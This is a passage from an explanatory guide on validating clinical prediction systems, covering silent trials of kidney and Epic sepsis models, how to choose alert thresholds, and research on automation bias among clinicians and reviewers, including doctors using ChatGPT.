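These tests find only the faults someone thought to look for, whereas a list of sources can reveal a gap nobody had considered. The test results also apply only to the version of the model that was tested, and the supplier's next update could invalidate all of them. A supplier that will neither let the buyer keep using the same version nor give notice before changing it should not get the contract for a critical function.

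## Testing the system where it will be used before it affects anyone

Even a complete and honest account of the training data describes cases from other places. To learn how a system performs on local cases, an organisation first runs it on the site's past records, then on live cases in a silent trial. It uses the results to choose an alert threshold, the score at which the system alerts staff. It then decides whether to test the system with staff, change something or stop.

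Testing starts with past records because they take little time and effort to use. A hospital can run a model on two years of patient records in a few days, check the results against what happened to those patients, and reject a bad model before anyone connects it to live data. But these records are complete, and somebody has usually cleaned and converted them for the test, whereas a silent trial uses the data as they arrive.

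The difference can be large, as Kwong, Erdman and colleagues found in *The silent trial* (2022). Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.90. (AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the AUC described earlier, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case.) From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients without showing the results to the doctors treating them. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

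The researchers first suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were younger than those in the original dataset and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the original model's AUROC rose to 0.84. Tests on the old images could not have revealed this problem. It affected nobody's treatment because no doctor had seen the model's output.

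### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague, so hospitals have wanted software to warn them. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose electronic record system a large share of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

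Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the stays divided like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
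|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

*sensitivity = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%*

*positive predictive value = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%*

*alerted stays per true case = 6,971 ÷ 843 = 8.3*

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis or would develop it. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives 15 instead of eight, but the counts above work out to eight, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, also gave eight when he explained the result. The count of eight assumes that staff assess each patient once. If they reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

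The model flagged 6,971 stays over the 319 days of the study, or about 22 new patients a day, of whom two or three had sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the flagged patients who had sepsis. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that those 183 patients were exactly the hard-to-recognise cases the model was meant to find. That is about four patients a week, which a hospital with enough staff might well think worth the effort. Epic also said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that a higher one would suit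 ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model found only a third of the cases at the low threshold and would have found even fewer at a higher one.

The deeper disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practice varies between hospitals and even departments. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team instead used public health surveillance criteria, or a diagnosis code backed by clinical signs of inflammation and organ damage, and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated: "We differ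 in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." A later study of the same version defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, so the definition may explain much of the gap. But hospitals buy a warning system to find cases their staff have not yet recognised, and the Michigan definition is more useful for that purpose.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) summarises a second Michigan study, which measured how much the timing of the scores matters. The study covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.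 The model seemed to be detecting that doctors were already worried. Checks on training data look for the same problem in inputs such as scan orders.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. One study compared nine of them, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses. This is likely because very sick patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it. Large specialist hospitals tend to have all three features, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects. This is a problem for buyers because the model helped least in the hospitals with the most sepsis to find.

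*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. The median alert came zero minutes before sepsis, and the model caught 15% of cases within a six-hour window.

Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's mean AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models and that four health systems had since validated the current sepsis model. The reply is partly fair, because the Northwell search ended in August 2025, before any study of the current model across several health systems had appeared. But more than 100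 health care organisations were still using the first version that month.

### The second version

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also changed its definition of sepsis to the international standard Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can train the new version on their own records.

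In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the four-system validation that Epic cites. They studied 227,091 encounters. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
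|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version also kept most of its performance, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. This largely addresses the most damaging criticism of the first version.

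MetroHealth had the best AUROC of any site, so its model ranked patients better than Oregon's. But a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were right because sepsis was much rarer there.

All four systems were already using the new version's alerts, so this was not a silent trial. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders define a suspected infection, so an alert can create the evidence that it was correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

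Two other studies did keep the scores hidden. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the new version on local records, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. They found an AUROC of 0.89. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the version that Epic supplies without local training, across 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals where it had been running silently.

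### Running a silent trial

The organisation should freeze the system, including the software that prepares its inputs, before the trial begins. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the results will mix two versions, only one of which the hospital will use. Dutta and colleagues kept the version, training settings and calibration unchanged throughout. A repaired system also needs a new trial. After Kwong and colleagues fixed the image format, they retrained their kidney model on the first trial's cases, so they could no longer test it on them. They ran a second silent trial on new patients, and the model's AUROC was 0.92.

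The hospital also has to write down its definition of a true case before anyone sees a result. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same encounters. The one most common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and 0.85, and the one for hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and 0.94. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these results could pick the one that gave the figure it preferred. The researchers also read 35 patient records to confirm that their database queries identified the right patients, a check that takes a day or two.

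All such definitions have gaps. Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it, counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom both the doctors and the model missed isn't counted as a miss. This problem can be much worse outside medicine. Suppose a benefits office silently tests a fraud score on 10,000 claims. The system flags 300, and investigators find that 120 of them are fraudulent. If nobody investigates the rest, the office cannot say how many frauds the system missed. So the office also investigates a random 500 of the 9,700 unflagged claims and finds five frauds, which suggests about 97 among all the unflagged claims. By that estimate, the system caught 120 of 217 frauds, a sensitivity of 55%. Because the sample contained only five frauds, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 35% to 74%.

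For every case, the trial should record which inputs were missing, when each one reached the system, and whether the system produced a score at all. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, a study of a different model, lists the gap between taking a measurement and entering it in the record among the things its own test left out. Missing scores can flatter a system badly. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one, and at Michigan these were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity there applies to the other 69.9%, so the share of all cases that the model would have flagged in advance is

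*0.60 × 0.699 = 42%*

At Emory, where the researchers excluded 9.8% of cases, the same calculation gives 54%. A warning could have gained the excluded patients less than an hour, so the drop may matter less than it seems. But a hospital that plans on 60% will get a lower figure than it expects.

Next, evaluators have to count alerts as staff will receive them. Most studies judge a patient's whole stay by its highest score, as if the system gave only one alert. Using this method, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

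Part of the difference arises because the whole-stay method leaves out some false alerts. If a patient sets off a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method doesn't count Monday's alert, even though the nurse on duty received it. Patients without sepsis also go home much sooner, so they have less time to set off a false alert. The 0.62 may be too low, because it averages results for separate hours after admission, and other studies of single scores have found 0.75 or more.

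Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to protect staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alerts blocked later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should therefore apply the same rule in its silent trial.

Alerts should be counted by shift and by location, because they do not arrive evenly. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of the scores at the Boston hospitals reached the alert threshold, compared with less than 3% afterwards. The emergency department would do most of the work of responding, even if the hospital's daily average looked reasonable.

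The system should also be tested on subgroups of patients. At a threshold of 25, the Boston model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 88% overall. Among patients over 69, specificity was only 68%, so the model flagged nearly a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Among those under 34, specificity was 99% but sensitivity was 35%. Using the same threshold for everyone therefore produced too many alerts for older patients and too few for younger ones. The sensitivity for younger patients is based on 54 cases, which gives a range of about 24% to 49%, still well below the overall figure. Performance can also differ between departments. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for scores in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A trial can also include deliberately difficult inputs, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI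 in orthopaedic research* suggests images distorted by metal implants.

How long should all this take? The number of true cases decides it, not the number of weeks. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the trial needs roughly

*true cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²*

Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points requires 246 cases. If 3% of patients have the condition, the hospital must follow about 8,200 patients, which takes 82 days if 100 arrive each day. A separate estimate for a group that accounts for a tenth of the cases requires 62 cases from that group, even with a margin of ten points, so the trial needs 620 cases in all and lasts nearly seven months. The hospital must then wait for the last patients' outcomes, which can take much longer for a question such as whether a child will need surgery.

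### Choosing the threshold and counting the work

A threshold from another hospital is a poor guide. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and Emory needed one of 37, although both used versions of the same product. The scores are also not percentages, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms was 9. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 a day across nine hospitals over the 168-day trial. If each alert took ten minutes to assess, the health system would need about 42 hours of staff time every day to find 29 patients with sepsis, some of whom doctors would have recognised anyway. The statistical method that picked this threshold weights sensitivity and specificity equally and doesn't account for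 how many nurses are on duty.

A hospital can instead start from the number of assessments it can manage. With *N* patients a day and base rate *p*,

*alerts per day = N × [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]*

Suppose 200 patients arrive each day, of whom six have sepsis, and the silent trial offers two thresholds:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found per day | Alerts per day |
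|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 82% | 81% | 4.9 | 41.8 |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 90% | 3.6 | 23.0 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 18.8 alerts but only 1.3 cases, so each extra case requires about 14 assessments. This is well above the lower threshold's average of about 8.5 alerts per case found, which may seem acceptable. If the staff can manage only 30 assessments a day, the lower threshold isn't practical, because about 12 alerts a day would go unanswered and nobody would have chosen which. The hospital could use the higher threshold, pay for more staff, or conclude that a system that misses 40% of cases isn't worth having.

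The threshold also depends on what staff will do with an alert. Dutta and colleagues found that no more than half of the model's alerts were correct, even at very high scores that few patients reached. A nurse can reasonably check a patient in response to such an alert, but it is a bad reason to start antibiotics automatically. The hospital should confirm its chosen threshold on later weeks of the trial, because a threshold chosen for doing best on one set of cases will usually do a little worse on the next.

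Duke University's Sepsis Watch shows that a sepsis model can perform well at new hospitals and still create a lot of checking. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four community emergency departments run by another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. This is strong evidence that a model can still perform well at a new site, though people who had worked on Sepsis Watch at Duke took part in the study, which used old records rather than a live feed.

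The same study reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.177 to 0.252. The curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold, so the area under it is roughly the average share of alerts that are right as the threshold drops and the model catches more cases. At 0.177, there are on average between five and six alerts for each true case, and at 0.252 there are about four. A hospital will do better or worse depending on the threshold it chooses.

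The two measures differ so much because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 however rare the condition is, but its area under the precision-recall curve equals the base rate. An area of 0.25 under that curve is therefore very good where 2% of patients have sepsis and unimpressive where 20% do, so a buyer needs to know how common sepsis is at each hospital before comparing the figure between them.

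Duke's own pilot is more informative about actual workload. It ran for six months in the emergency department. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. A department can use numbers like these to plan its staffing.

### Deciding whether to continue

The organisation should write down its conditions for continuing before the trial starts, when nobody has a result to defend. A hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 70% overall and 60% in every large subgroup, no more than ten alerts per shift, and a score for at least 95% of patients within an hour of arrival. If no alert threshold meets all of these conditions, the hospital should not deploy the system, or should not deploy it yet. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*,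 a review from 2026, recommends choosing explicitly at this stage between expanding, revising and stopping. Stopping needs to be a real option, because a team that has spent a year connecting the software will be tempted to treat a bad result as a reason for another adjustment.

No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, February 2026) searched for trials published between 2015 and 2025, found 891 articles and included 75. These studies differed in what they called a silent trial, why they ran one and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the system's output against what was clinically true of the patients at the site, and they reported relatively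 little about the people who would use the system. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the kidney trial in Toronto, leads a project to write guidelines and would like silent trials to become mandatory.

Better guidelines could not remove the main limit of a silent trial. Because nobody sees the output, the trial cannot show whether nurses will act on an alert, ignore the twentieth one of the night, or stop looking closely at patients without one. Dutta and colleagues say that good performance in a silent trial does not necessarily mean that the system will benefit patients.

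The error can go in either direction. MetroHealth, one of the four health systems in the later validation, checked Epic's original model on its own patients before trying it live, according to Epic's head of nursing in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021). MetroHealth sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the result can't be credited to the score alone, and a test of such an arrangement has to include the staff.

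## Why people reviewing a system miss its errors, and what helps

The chance, *m*, that staff miss a system's error depends heavily on the review step, when someone looks at an output and accepts, changes or rejects it. In experiments with flight simulators, medical images and computer code, reviewers have often missed more than half of the errors.

Omission and commission errors need different checks. If a system fails to flag a cancer, a radiologist can catch the omission only by searching the whole image. If it flags a harmless spot, she can avoid a commission error by examining that spot closely. A reviewer can be good at one check and poor at the other, so an organisation should measure performance on each separately.

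### Attention moves to other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiments on automation complacency, in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation. The group's earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the set-up with 24 volunteers. Each volunteer steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten-minute block. The software usually detected a fault, turned on a red light and corrected the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to spot the fault from the pointer and press a key.

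For half the volunteers, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and nine for the rest. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the changing software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. They averaged 82%, compared with 33% for those with the unchanging software, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

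Both groups had detected faults equally well by hand, so ability does not explain the gap. When the researchers gave people nothing to do except watch the gauges, they detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability varied or not. The combination of constant reliability and other work caused the poor detection. This was partly because the experimenters had told the volunteers to concentrate on steering and fuel, but many workplaces give similar instructions. A nurse who checks risk scores between medication rounds is in the same position as the volunteers who missed failures, and a hospital that wants her to catch errors has to give her time to do only that.

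Software that missed nearly half the faults produced about as much complacency as software that missed one in eight. The subgroups were so small that the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference, but the result suggests that staff can become complacent even about a system that is consistently mediocre.

One of the five studies in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people working with and without automation. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events that needed a response. Half had a monitor that announced events and told them what to do, and the rest had only their gauges and a map. The experimenters warned the first group that the monitor sometimes erred and that the gauges and map never did.

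Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On average, they also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Even so, the monitor helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and no sign of the new errors. Blind faith is not a good explanation for the students' failure to check the monitor, because they thought it was about 82% reliable when it was really 94% reliable.

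### Why a second person may not help

Students who felt the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Responsibility can also spread between people. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second crew member would catch what the first one missed. They used the same simulation, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The monitor again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

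On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the students on their own. If each person misses 31% of the events (1.85 ÷ 6) and the two miss them independently, both should miss only

*0.31 × 0.31 = about 10%*

The pairs got none of that benefit. One reason may be that the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the first could press the buttons. Both also watched the same screen and heard from the same monitor. The result suggests that adding a colleague may not help if that person sees what the reviewer sees and has other work to do. It provides little evidence about two people who record their judgements separately, before either sees the other's answer.

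The experiment also tested simpler fixes. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must verify. Students who first learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Learning about the bias gives people a reason to doubt an instruction they receive, but they still don't know when to look for something that nobody has mentioned.

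Holding one person accountable may help more. In another experiment from 2000, the same three researchers found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. Having someone sign a form provides only weak accountability if nobody ever asks them to explain a decision.

### The output anchors judgement

Once reviewers have seen a system's answer, they tend to start from it and adjust. A standard way to measure this anchoring treats the final judgement as a weighted average:

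*final judgement = (1 − w) × own first judgement + w × system's output*

A weight *w* of 0 means the person ignores the system, and a weight of 1 means the person copies it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, estimated these weights for 28 pathology experts, who judged the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts judged every image first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. They judged half of the images under time pressure.

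The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first judgement. Suppose an expert estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI estimates 40%. With equal weights, the expert's final answer is 30%. One common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, so the laboratory would run the test. If the expert's first estimate was right, the sample has too little tumour DNA, and the test can miss a mutation that affects the patient's treatment.

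Moving towards advice is often sensible. If a second opinion is independent and about as good as your own, it is reasonable to average the two. The experts in this study were more accurate with the AI than without it. The harm comes from giving a wrong estimate nearly as much weight as a right one.

In about 7% of the judgements made with AI, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after a wrong AI estimate. The rate is higher among judgements where the AI was wrong, because the 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side for a quarter of the images, 7% of all judgements would be 28% of those in which it could have misled an expert.

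Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it led experts to give the AI more weight, and their wrong answers were further from the truth. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement in accuracy.

Experience only partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions in an earlier, widely cited experiment on breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

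| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system in the experiment was fictional, and its 30% error rate after a perfect start is unlike that of a commercial product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, therefore cautions against applying the figures to clinical practice. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts badly, but not how often this happens in clinics.

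Expertise helped more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers called the scans normal 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called them normal 63% of the time with or without AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study from routine care in which a computer had wrongly labelled heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

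### What the system does not flag

A newer mammography experiment used a commercial tool's real errors and found partly opposite results. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which a University of Nottingham group published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 healthy cases the tool wrongly flagged, their specificity improved from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

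The false marks did little damage, while the missing ones did a great deal. A likely reason is that a reader can judge a marked spot in seconds but has nothing in particular to check in an unmarked image.

The readers' eye movements are weaker evidence. On cancers that the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47, a small change compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. AuntMinnie also reports slightly shorter fixations on these cases, but a conference summary of the study, *Automation bias in action* (2026), attributes the shorter fixations to the false marks. The case mix was also artificial, since two-thirds of the cases were cancers and the tool was wrong on nearly half of all cases. In screening, cancers are rare, and cancers left unflagged are even rarer.

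### Rarer errors are harder to catch

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that missed cases rise as a disease becomes less common. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in images of cluttered objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

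As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers can miss a larger share of them. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 100 get through. The supplier then releases a version that gets only 100 wrong, but reviewers now catch 30%, so 70 get through.

*old version: 500 × (1 − 0.80) = 100 uncaught errors*

*new version: 100 × (1 − 0.30) = 70 uncaught errors*

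The system has become five times better, and uncaught errors have fallen by only 30%.

| | Errors | Caught | Uncaught | Cases reviewed per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 80% caught | 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| New version, 30% caught | 100 | 30 | 70 | 333 |
| New version, 80% still caught | 100 | 80 | 20 | 125 |

The catch rates are invented, and the fall from 80% to 30% is steeper than in Wolfe's experiment. In this example, the new version could not be worse than the old one, because even with no review it would let through 100 errors, as many as the old one. But a safety case that assumed the catch rate would stay at 80% would predict 20 uncaught errors instead of the actual 70.

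The last column determines how much reviewing time each caught error takes. At three minutes a case, reviewing everything takes 500 hours, which is an hour and a quarter per error caught with the old version and nearly 17 hours with the new one. A manager who sees so few corrections will be tempted to cut the reviewers' time, which would lower the catch rate further. At this point it is reasonable to ask whether reviewing every case is still the best use of those hours.

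### When staff stop responding

The opposite fault is to ignore a system that is right, usually after a long run of false alarms. In experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so if one alarm in ten is real, they respond to roughly one in ten.

Applied to a hospital, this can wipe out most of a system's value. At Michigan Medicine, Epic's first sepsis model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were right. If nurses acted on 12% of the alerts, chosen at random, the share of sepsis patients who got a response would be

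*0.33 × 0.12 = about 4%*

Nurses will respond more often to patients who look ill, instead of choosing at random, so the real figure would be higher. But the nurses would have noticed those patients without an alert.

Ignoring an alert is sometimes the right decision. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which were irrelevant to the patient. A high override rate is therefore as much a problem with the alerts as with the doctors. But doctors who get used to overriding alerts may also override the few that matter, and telling staff to take every alert seriously only adds to the work that caused the habit.

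A person can ignore a system's alarms and still assume that nothing is wrong when it raises none. The Nottingham readers did something like this, dismissing many of the false marks but missing more of the cancers that the system had not marked. Staff who override alerts are therefore not necessarily sceptical of the system in general.

### Doctors with a language model

Language models can make errors harder to spot because they argue for wrong answers as fluently as for right ones. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested this effect on doctors in a randomised trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate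 their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for 22 physicians, and left all the recommendations unchanged for the other 22. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

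Three physicians scored each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

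These averages probably understate the effect of a planted error, since half of the second group's cases had none. If those physicians did as well on the three sound cases as the first group did overall, their score *x* on the other three follows from

*(84.9 + x) ÷ 2 = 73.3, so x = 61.7*

The drop would be about 23 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

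The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect participants from flawed advice. Every participant received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It also doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Part of the gap between the groups may be the benefit of good advice that the second group lost.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made the more basic objection that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so a lower score after wrong advice from ChatGPT is not in itself evidence of automation bias. To test for that bias, the trial would need another group that received the same recommendations, including the errors, attributed to a human colleague. Automation bias would be the extent to which doctors followed the errors more often when they were attributed to ChatGPT. If the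 source made no difference, the trial had measured ordinary persuasion. A further group with no advice would show whether the flawed recommendations did net harm.

The objection is sound, and it also applies to the mammography experiments. For a hospital, it affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the risk, because a wrong diagnosis harms patients either way. Warnings about AI might help if doctors trust software too much, but if any well-written argument can mislead them, the hospital has to get them to examine the case independently.

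Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, with errors planted in three. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families.

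Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is encouraging for a measure that costs so little, although given the width of the interval, the benefit could be trivial or could make up most of the loss in the first trial. The physicians saw both cues together, so a hospital cannot tell whether it needs the reminder, the colours or both.

The colours may also help less in practice. The researchers deliberately put the errors into the recommendations, and three other models may fairly easily detect a mistake that none of them would have made. But models learn from similar material, so they can make the same mistake. All three would then approve the wrong answer, and the doctor would see a green light. A hospital should test such a display on errors that its system makes on its own.

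### People who oversee AI agents

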